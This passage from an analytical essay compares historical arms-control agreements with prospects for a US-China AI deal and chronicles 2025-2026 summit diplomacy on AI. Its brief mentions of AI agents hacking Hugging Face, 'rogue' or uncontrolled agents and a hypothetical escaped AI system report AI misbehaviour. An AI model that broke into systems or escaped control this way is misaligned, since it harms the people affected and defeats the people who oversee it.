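| Average price of electricity, late 2025 | $0.18 per kWh | $0.08 per kWh |

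The leader is bearing most of the cost, as an exhaustion scenario requires. But AI, unlike battleships, brings in revenue. Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. However, JPMorganChase found in May that capital spending was growing faster than revenue in both countries, so it is not yet clear that the investment will pay off.

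Rising revenue weakens the case for a deal. In the illustration, two sides at parity preferred a deal only because racing cost them money. If sales covered that cost, both would refuse. But if the deal let companies keep selling their existing models, they would keep that revenue and save the cost of developing new ones.

The other obstacle is that private money funds most of the AI race. In 1921 the governments that signed the treaty were also paying for the ships. The US Treasury pays for few data centres and collects tax on the profits, so it has no comparable reason to want a limit. An investor who thinks the spending has gone too far can sell shares, and a company that runs out of money can leave the race, as Germany did, without any negotiation with China.

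This does not block the mechanism completely. AI companies might each want to spend less but fear falling behind the others, and those that accepted a limit at home would want Chinese competitors to face it too. American CFC makers supported an international agreement for much the same reason. But the AI companies would have to ask for an international agreement, and they would probably try to reach one among themselves first.

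The public can also end up paying part of the cost. JPMorganChase cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their area. The bank also lists permits, grid connections and worker shortages among the causes of delay to new power generation. An electricity shortage would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, whose main shortage is advanced chips. Washington might then want a limit on both countries, while Beijing might prefer to wait.

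Borrowing is a less visible risk. The bank expects technology companies to account for 4 percent of bond issuance in 2026 and 10 percent by 2030. It calls this manageable but warns that more debt would leave the wider financial system more exposed if returns are lower than expected. A government that had to rescue lenders, or pay for data centres itself to stay ahead of China, would start to feel the cost as Lloyd George's government did.

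AI scenarios give little weight to the cost of the race or to economic exhaustion, even though the data centres under construction in 2028 in Plan A cost twice the American military budget, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. This is understandable in scenarios where AI becomes more profitable every year.

### If the investment collapses

"The Plateau", a scenario of stalled progress in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), is an exception. A trade war helps dry up investment, and by late 2026 American and Chinese defence analysts no longer expect AI to give either country a decisive military advantage. The leading company gambles on one last training run, using five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the result is disappointing and AI shares crash.

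In the other ending, the last run succeeds and investment returns. Hackers then strip the safeguards from a freely available rival model, leading to a wave of cyberattacks. In response, the United States, the European Union and China hastily pass matching laws against the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, though companies can still build more powerful systems in private. The earlier shortage of money plays no part in the decision to pass these laws.

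In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, an investment collapse removes the need for a deal because generals worry less about AI when its progress disappoints investors. That seems right if AI has stopped improving. But investors want profits within a few years, so they may give up on a technology that still worries defence ministries. If AI companies ran out of money while their systems kept getting more capable, both governments would have to choose between paying for the race themselves and agreeing to limit it, a situation that would be the closest modern equivalent of 1921.

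A treaty would then require unusually little sacrifice, because the governments would mostly be giving up projects that investors had already abandoned. But both countries would have to run short of money at about the same time. China spends less and relies more on state support, so Beijing might see a crash confined to America as a chance to catch up.

Unlike an unfinished battleship, a bankrupt company's chips would still be usable after a crash, and somebody would buy them at a low price. Negotiators would therefore have to deal with existing chips as well as limit new construction, as Hughes did when he listed ships for scrapping.

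The rival powers might have little time to negotiate. In the scenario's first ending, investors start to regain confidence within about a year of the crash. The Washington treaty took slightly longer than that from Borah's resolution to the signing, and its negotiators had the simpler task of counting ships.

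## New leaders, existing talks and fear of third parties

A government that can no longer afford a race still needs a leader willing to negotiate and terms both sides can accept. Some arms agreements have followed a change of leader. Others took their terms from proposals experts had written years earlier, or began because two rivals both feared that a third party would get the weapon. AI scenarios include all three causes but seldom make any of them the turning point.

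### What Gorbachev changed

The Soviet Union had three new leaders in less than two and a half years: Yuri Andropov in November 1982, Konstantin Chernenko in February 1984 and Mikhail Gorbachev in March 1985. Andropov's negotiators walked out of the missile talks, and Chernenko's government agreed in January 1985 to return. Gorbachev took office on 11 March and the talks opened the next day, so he can't have caused them to resume, though he did change what the Soviet Union would accept during them.

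In July 1985 Gorbachev replaced Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister for 28 years, with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had almost no diplomatic experience. In September 1986 Soviet negotiators in Stockholm accepted short-notice inspections of military exercises on their own territory, with no right to refuse. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister. That December he signed the INF Treaty, which covered a new missile, the SS-23, that Soviet generals insisted was outside the agreed range.

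Gorbachev is good evidence that a particular leader can matter, since Andropov and Chernenko were also new leaders and signed nothing comparable. He still took two years and nine months to sign an agreement, and he led the side with the weaker economy. The closest equivalent today would be a new leader in Beijing.

A new leader makes a change of policy more likely, but the change may be away from a deal. Jimmy Carter inherited the outline of a second SALT treaty in January 1977 and proposed much deeper cuts. Moscow flatly rejected them, and the treaty was not signed until June 1979. Two weeks after taking office, Joe Biden extended New START for five years, which he could do quickly because the treaty already allowed for it. Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in his second year.

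### Hawks, doves and the Senate

Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and in February 1972 he flew to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) sets out and extends the theory about voters behind the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Leaders know more about foreign affairs than voters do, so when a dove, a leader who generally favours compromise, proposes peace with a rival, voters can't tell whether conditions are right or the leader would have proposed it anyway. A hawk dislikes compromise, so voters assume that a hawk who proposes it must have good reasons.

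Goldfien adds that this advantage depends on elections. A dictator doesn't have to convince voters, and the senior officials who can restrain some dictators are usually well informed already, so a hawkish reputation does little to persuade them. In an autocracy, the leader's desire for a deal is what matters, and doves want one more than hawks do. The best pair of peacemakers would therefore be a hawk from a democracy and a dove from an autocracy. Goldfien finds this pairing in Reagan and Gorbachev, and in the peace that Menachem Begin of Israel made with Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

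The two cases differ in most other ways, which helps rule out some alternative explanations. But both ended in peace, so they don't show how often such a pair succeeds or whether other pairs do worse. Mao was not a dove, and he and Nixon both feared the Soviet Union, whose troops had fought Chinese troops on their border in 1969. Their meeting produced a joint statement but no arms limit, and the two countries did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979.

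The Senate, which must approve a treaty by two-thirds of the members voting, provides a rough test of the American half of the theory.

| Treaty and year of vote | President at the time | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1969 | Nixon, Republican | 83–15 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 |
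| START I, 1992 | George H. W. Bush, Republican | 93–6 |
| START II, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | 87–4 |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1997 | Clinton, Democrat | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 |

No Republican president in the table got fewer than 83 votes. Clinton was the only Democrat to do as well, with START II, which his Republican predecessor had signed. Bower (2008) notes that people considered the rejection of the comprehensive test ban the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. But party is a crude measure of hawkishness, and a simpler explanation is that Democratic senators tend to support arms control whoever is president, so a Republican president starts with most of the other party's votes.

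In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz agree that doves start with a credibility problem but argue that winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators can overcome it. That support can be expensive. While seeking votes for New START, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. A president who wanted an AI treaty might have to win votes in a similar way, perhaps by promising money for military AI, which China would notice.

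### Does Plan A's president fit?

Plan A gives its president some of Reagan's language. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the chapter on 2029 opens with "Trust, but verify", and the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end". But the theory depends on surprise, and a president who campaigned for months for a deal with China cannot surprise anyone by proposing one. The president has a mandate instead, which may be better because voters have already backed a deal.

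The mandate is weaker in the Senate, where only about a third of members face election in any one year. The president could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs by asking both houses to approve the deal by simple majority, as Nixon did with the Interim Agreement of 1972, but later presidents might find such a deal easier to abandon. A deal that runs from 2029 to 2040 has to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. Friedman argues that a credible plan would need domestic laws that could outlast a change of leaders.

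A hawk could still make the deal. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thinks only a right-wing president could do it, and cites Nixon. Another reader, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, quotes a line in which both candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", so a known critic of China could come to support a deal before the vote.

Guerreschi, who heads a coalition of non-governmental organisations, doesn't want to wait for 2029. His group is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to take the lead on a treaty with China. The theory gives this plan some support, because few voters would suspect Trump of being soft on a rival. But according to the same theory, hawks who could sell a deal often don't want one, and Trump has said that he will not put the brakes on AI.

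The larger gap is that Plan A's election changes the leader in Washington but not in Beijing. A new American president could help, since the side ahead usually needs more persuading, but Gorbachev's case offers no evidence of this. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and would be 75 when the new president took office. The Communist Party's congress in autumn 2027 could replace him, and on Goldfien's theory a dovish successor would have more freedom to make concessions than an American dove would. A scenario that uses a new leader as the trigger might do better to start with that congress than with the American election.

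### Proposals waiting for a crisis

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments sometimes act suddenly on ideas they have ignored for years. He described three streams that develop mostly independently: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists keep refining, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shift, and advocates rush to use it to promote their proposals. The window soon closes, so officials choose from proposals that already exist.

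A crisis determines when governments act, but what they do depends largely on earlier work. Kingdon based his theory on interviews about American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. It needs adapting for treaties because an agreement between rivals requires a policy window in each capital at the same time, while a domestic reform requires only one.

Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A in similar terms, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change comes in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Plan A's writers have since been preparing for such an opportunity. Hamamoto reports that they published ideas for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September, and that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

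The nuclear age also had existing proposals. In 1955, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for scientists from both blocs to discuss the danger of nuclear war, and 22 scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The Pugwash conferences became a regular unofficial channel. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend, which limited their independence but also meant that the government was likely to hear what they learned. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow meeting in late 1960, weeks before he became Kennedy's science adviser.

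At the 1962 conference in London, American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to reduce the number of inspections under a test ban. That December Khrushchev offered to accept three on Soviet soil, but this did not settle the argument over inspections. Another proposal did better but took much longer. In early 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, told a Pugwash meeting in India that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and Premier Kosygin still rejected the argument at Glassboro in 1967. The ABM Treaty came in 1972. By then Soviet scientists knew the argument well, and both governments had developed other reasons to want a limit on missile defences.

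The Geneva conference of 1958 was more direct, because the governments appointed the experts themselves. Its design for a monitoring network gave the test ban talks a starting point when they opened ten weeks later. Agreed terms like these can save years, but they can also become an obstacle when the science changes. American underground tests that autumn suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When Washington presented the new data in January 1959, Soviet negotiators refused to reopen what they considered settled.

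### The drafts on the shelf for AI

The nearest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met four times between October 2023 and July 2025. Its leading figures include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, which included copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

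Other exchanges are closer to foreign policy. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since 2019 and have compiled a shared glossary. This helps negotiators who might otherwise use the same word for different things. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. None of the best-known Western participants in the International Dialogues has since taken a post like Wiesner's in Washington.

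The fullest text comes from one side only. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It would work as follows:

- The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations, and would have to approve and monitor those above 10^22.
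- Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips of the H100 class, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Members would also ban research into better algorithms that brought superintelligence closer, but people could go on using existing AI.
- An executive council, at first just the United States and China, could change the thresholds.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist. They want measures ready for when world leaders are "mobilized", and they include a version that governments could adopt in stages. They also concede that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty and that inspections might leak sensitive information.

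Like the Geneva network, the draft could go out of date. Two models had already exceeded its upper threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. As algorithms improve, a limit written in 2025 would also allow more capable systems by 2029. The council's power to revise the thresholds is a sensible answer if Washington and Beijing could agree on the revisions.

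A harder problem is that Chinese officials had no part in writing this text, while the International Dialogues, which do have Chinese participants, have produced principles but no treaty clauses. The 1958 experts had a detailed design and the backing of both governments. If an AI crisis made negotiation possible next year, negotiators would have less to work from than Eisenhower and Khrushchev had. Even a complete text does not create such an opportunity by itself. Governments finished the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, and it has still not come into force.

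### A bargain to keep others out

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. President Johnson soon appointed a committee to advise him on stopping other countries from following, and in January 1965 it recommended a much stronger effort. Soviet leaders were more worried about West Germany. The United States was promoting a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, which Soviet leaders saw as a German route to the bomb. The United States dropped the plan, and by the end of 1966 the two governments had largely agreed on the central wording of a treaty. They submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, three years and eight months after the Chinese test.

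Ireland had been pressing for such a treaty at the United Nations since 1958, and the test made the idea more urgent. The superpowers feared different countries, but wanting the same rule was enough for them to agree.

Under that rule, the five countries that had tested a bomb by then could keep their weapons but not pass them on. The others promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they received a right to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. China, whose test had spurred the effort, did not join until 1992.

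In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty a case of a leading power restraining itself to get a deal. That is true only in a narrow sense. The United States gave up sharing its weapons, but the treaty, which the two superpowers wrote, put binding limits only on other countries' arsenals. Neither superpower had to give up any warheads, and both went on adding long-range ones.

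Rivals can cooperate quickly against outsiders because doing so gives neither an advantage over the other. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that a Soviet satellite had spotted South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The two governments and their allies put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned the test within weeks. In April 2004 the United States, Russia and China all voted for a Security Council resolution that obliges every country to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

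### Other countries, criminals and open models

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Third parties therefore give Washington and Beijing a much stronger reason to widen an existing deal than to start one, since neither expects a third country to win the race.

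In Plan A, other countries join in exchange for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls including them a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests, and have leverage because they make or control much of the chip supply. The nuclear record supports him. West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1975 and Japan only in 1976, after long arguments about inspections and their civil nuclear industries. Plan A itself seems to allow for such demands in one of its alternative futures. Hamamoto describes six middle powers, including Japan and India, pressing for a deal that would prevent runaway AI progress and let them build advanced systems themselves.

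Terrorists and criminals are a more promising common enemy, because governments can fear them without believing that their own AI might turn on them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he ranks terrorists with biological weapons last among the five dangers he worries about, after loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war and lost jobs. Governments might well rank these dangers differently.

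China and the United States have both acknowledged the danger of third parties misusing AI. In October 2023, China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens, and proposed better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. That September, Trump told the United Nations that he would lead an effort to use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

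The United States and China have a weaker shared interest in stopping hackers. Anthropic said in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and Beijing denied involvement. Washington will hesitate to work with Beijing on defences against criminal hackers while it suspects Beijing of hacking too.

Open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download, make misuse harder to stop because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the files. A rule against publishing the most capable ones would resemble the nuclear powers' 1968 promise not to pass on their weapons, and one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario includes such laws. But the American plan of 2025 encourages open models because of their "geostrategic value", and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba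 have won users around the world by publishing theirs. Each country would have to give up a way of competing with the other, which the nuclear powers did not have to do.

If they did agree, both could still race towards superintelligence in secret. An escaped AI system is the only third party that might change this. Both governments would want to stop it from gaining power, as they would a terrorist group. But it would most likely come from one of their own laboratories, so stopping it would mean limiting what those laboratories build.

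## What has brought Washington and Beijing to talk

American and Chinese leaders have been making agreements about hacking and AI since 2015, so the two countries have already tried some of these triggers on each other. The evidence about motives is thinner than for the nuclear cases, because most official papers are still secret and officials who brief reporters have their own reasons to shape their accounts. But the dates are public and rule out some explanations.

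### Sanctions and stolen trade secrets

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of theft from Western companies to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. The two governments set up a working group on hacking that summer. China suspended it in May 2014, when the United States indicted five of the unit's officers.

The threat of sanctions worked better. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let him punish foreign hackers and the companies that profited from them. At the end of August, newspapers reported that sanctions on Chinese companies were almost ready, less than a month before Xi Jinping was due in Washington on a state visit. Xi quickly sent the Communist Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial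 gain. They also agreed to regular ministerial talks and a hotline for urgent cases.

Washington had wanted this promise for years, so the threat of sanctions only had to persuade Beijing. Xi's visit set a deadline, because sanctions announced that month would have humiliated him. The other shock of that summer, the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, does less to explain the agreement. Many officials blamed China for the theft, but the agreement did not bar governments from spying on each other.

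How well the promise held is hard to measure. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. Xi was then reorganising the army and fighting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. In November 2018, during Donald Trump's first trade war with China, a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The agreement had no provision for inspections or penalties, so the United States could only threaten sanctions again.

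### One meeting in Geneva

Washington and Beijing began talking about AI without an accident, a leak or a near-war over it. Relations had been very poor since August 2022, when Beijing cut off military contacts over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Xi met President Biden at Woodside, California, to repair some of the damage, and they agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed a channel for AI emergencies.

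The officials who met in Geneva in May 2024 did not share that conviction equally. According to four attendees, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought China's leaders felt much less urgent about the issue than the Americans and expected a long process.

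Soviet Premier Kosygin had similarly changed the subject at Glassboro in 1967. In both cases the side that was ahead asked for talks, and the other side suspected that talks would keep it behind. The Geneva talks produced no agreement. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that two years later they were still the only official dialogue Washington and Beijing had held on AI.

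### A promise that cost nothing

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security, though he accepts that it may look like an easy one.

No crisis came before the statement, and China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms that July in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Most of the wording already existed, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Biden had two months left in office, which gave his side a reason to finish. Beijing's reasons are less clear, but the promise only committed China to what it was already doing.

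Nobody has publicly accused either country of breaking the promise, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it. Sullivan hoped the promise would lead to more, and he told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he found them far more relaxed about AI and not particularly interested.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and agreed a truce in their trade war, but they did not restart the AI talks. By May 2026, American officials were discussing an emergency channel for AI with China. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change to "shared alarm in Beijing and Washington" over Anthropic's Mythos, the model that could find and exploit weaknesses in government, bank and hospital computers. Sullivan said that the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

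On the American side, this explanation is convincing because officials also changed policy at home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was shaken by a meeting with the heads of the largest American banks about the banks' vulnerabilities, according to the Los Angeles Times, and then argued inside the government for reviewing new models before release. After complaints from Silicon Valley, the White House promised that reviews would be voluntary. Bessent was already one of Trump's main negotiators with China, so he could raise his concerns in those talks.

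The evidence about Beijing is weaker. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Sullivan thought China felt more urgency about the issue and had more at stake in it than before. But both men served in the same American administration. China's foreign ministry would not even confirm that talks were planned, and when a reporter asked on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side, its spokesperson offered no information.

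Mythos could have alarmed Beijing in two ways. A model that can break into American banks can presumably break into Chinese ones, and Beijing might fear criminals with such a tool as much as Washington did. Mythos also showed how far ahead the American companies were. The Los Angeles Times adds that being behind could help China in negotiations, because Beijing has won concessions in past talks by claiming to lag.

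Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety. Fudan University (2026) wrote afterwards that the visit had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Like the one reached at Woodside, the agreement was only to hold talks, and for four months little seemed to come of it. In mid-September Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that officials were supposed to have met at least once before Xi's visit to Washington, and that this now looked very unlikely. He suspected that having few limits on AI suited both leaders "just fine".

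### Rogue agents and the Washington summit

Between the two summits, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and by September some of the most powerful people in the industry were calling for a slower pace. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said fears of catastrophe had pushed AI to the top of the summit agenda.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that China's spy chief published an article that week warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the newspaper that Xi's government was saying the same in private. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that China was following the Hugging Face incident and similar ones very closely, and seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind.

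But Xi had warned of a "loss of control" over AI in June, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. The incidents may have deepened his concern but did not start it. Remler also thought it a huge leap from fearing an uncontrollable AI to wanting an international agreement, especially for a government that believes it is negotiating from a weaker position. The Party could respond to the same fear by tightening control over its own companies.

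The American campaign for a slowdown irritated Beijing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would be able to slow down. China's foreign ministry complained that "narratives of threat" disrupted global AI governance. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that China's government rejects calls to slow down, as many American officials do, and sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Amodei may have needed to mention the lead to persuade Washington, but doing so confirmed Beijing's suspicion that the United States was seeking dominance.

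Trump's public statements were also discouraging. He called the fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Shortly before the summit, he said that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). His advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate at all, and senior officials doubted that anybody could verify or enforce a deal.

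Bessent still pursued a smaller aim, saying on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. He met Chinese officials that weekend, only days before Xi arrived, so the meeting Kennedy had given up on did take place. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on the emergency channel. Bessent had said that the risks under discussion included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-government groups, according to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site.

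The two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Each sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The two texts match almost word for word, so officials had evidently negotiated the substance. The White House also said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

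AI was one of many subjects on which Trump and Xi reached agreements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed on better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), China's government welcomed the AI talks as an "important pathway" for advancing the technology, which doesn't suggest restraint.

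### Bessent's speech and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this commits either country to slowing AI development.

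Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi was still promoting cooperation on AI on the eve of the next meeting. The two leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, and also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. The Korea Times had taken this meeting to be the exchange on AI promised for November; if so, AI got only part of the hour.

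Accounts of the result differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on minimum safety rules, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and the claim needs better support. The Chinese account is more modest. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control.

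The clearest new item is the understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described to CNBC. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much vaguer, since nobody has said which actions count as major.

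Trump ruled out anything stronger on the same day. In his speech to other leaders, he opposed "globalist regulation" but, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026), acknowledged that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling. His party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

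### Why 2026 and not 2025

Xi and Trump held three summits in 2026, with a fourth planned for Miami in December, and trade was on the agenda every time. The summits and trade bargaining could explain the AI agreements even if Mythos and the summer's incidents had no effect. Comparing the leaders' meetings since 2015 helps to separate these causes.

| Leaders' meeting | What had happened beforehand | Result on hacking or AI |
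|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2015 | Threat of sanctions | Promise not to steal trade secrets, hotline |
| Woodside, November 2023 | Spread of ChatGPT, chip controls | Agreement to hold talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Geneva talks, end of Biden's term | Statement on nuclear weapons |
| Busan, October 2025 | Trade war | No AI talks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Mythos | Agreement to hold talks |
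| Washington, September 2026 | Rogue agents, calls for a slowdown | Dialogue, incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | New chip restrictions | Spoken understanding on military AI |

The most useful comparison with the Beijing summit is the Busan meeting, where the same two leaders had a bigger trade dispute to settle but did not revive the AI dialogue. Mythos appeared between the two meetings, and American officials changed their minds about talks within weeks. Other things had changed too, and relations between the two countries had improved since the truce. But of the possible causes of the May agreement, the evidence is strongest for Mythos.

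The summit calendar explains the timing. Trump accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing in November 2025, before Mythos appeared, and a senior official said in May that the White House wanted to use the meeting to start a conversation about AI. Every result in the table came from a meeting between presidents, while the one official AI meeting held away from a summit, in Geneva, produced nothing. This pattern may exaggerate the importance of summits, because governments like to save good news for them. Still, a deadline plainly helped in September 2026, when officials met on the last weekend available after letting four months go by.

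Trade bargaining made it easier for the leaders to meet, and perhaps made both want good news to announce. It does not explain why they chose AI. Neither government has said it made the AI promises in exchange for anything on tariffs or coal, and the promises required too little of either side to need much in return. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls. Trade would matter far more in negotiations over a real limit on AI, because inspectors would have to count the same chips that China wants to buy.

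The summer's incidents seem to have changed what the two governments discussed. In May the worry was mainly about hacking. By September Bessent was also talking about uncontrolled agents, and a channel for reporting them had an obvious use. But the idea of an emergency channel dated from Woodside, and the White House had returned to it in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident. As with Chernobyl, an accident happened when diplomats already had a proposal to work from, though this time the result took longer and settled less.

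Mythos frightened officials because of what it could do and because hackers of any nationality might use it, not because of an accident or misalignment. That is closer to the capability scares in Plan A than to the leak in *AI 2027*. It also moved Washington, the leader in the race, which the earlier illustration suggests is the harder side to persuade. But Washington only came to want talks, and it kept trying to win the race while they went on.

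### Talks and an unfinished channel

The United States and China have agreed to talks on AI, the lowest grade of agreement, and in principle to one risk-management measure, the incident channel. They have not agreed to any binding limit on AI development, and neither government has said it wants one.

Even the channel is incomplete, since the September announcement did not say which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident would justify using it. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, would Washington have to report it at once, or only after the company had worked out what happened? An early warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would also tell Beijing about a weakness in a leading American system. And before Washington could warn Beijing, the company would have to notice the break-in and report it.

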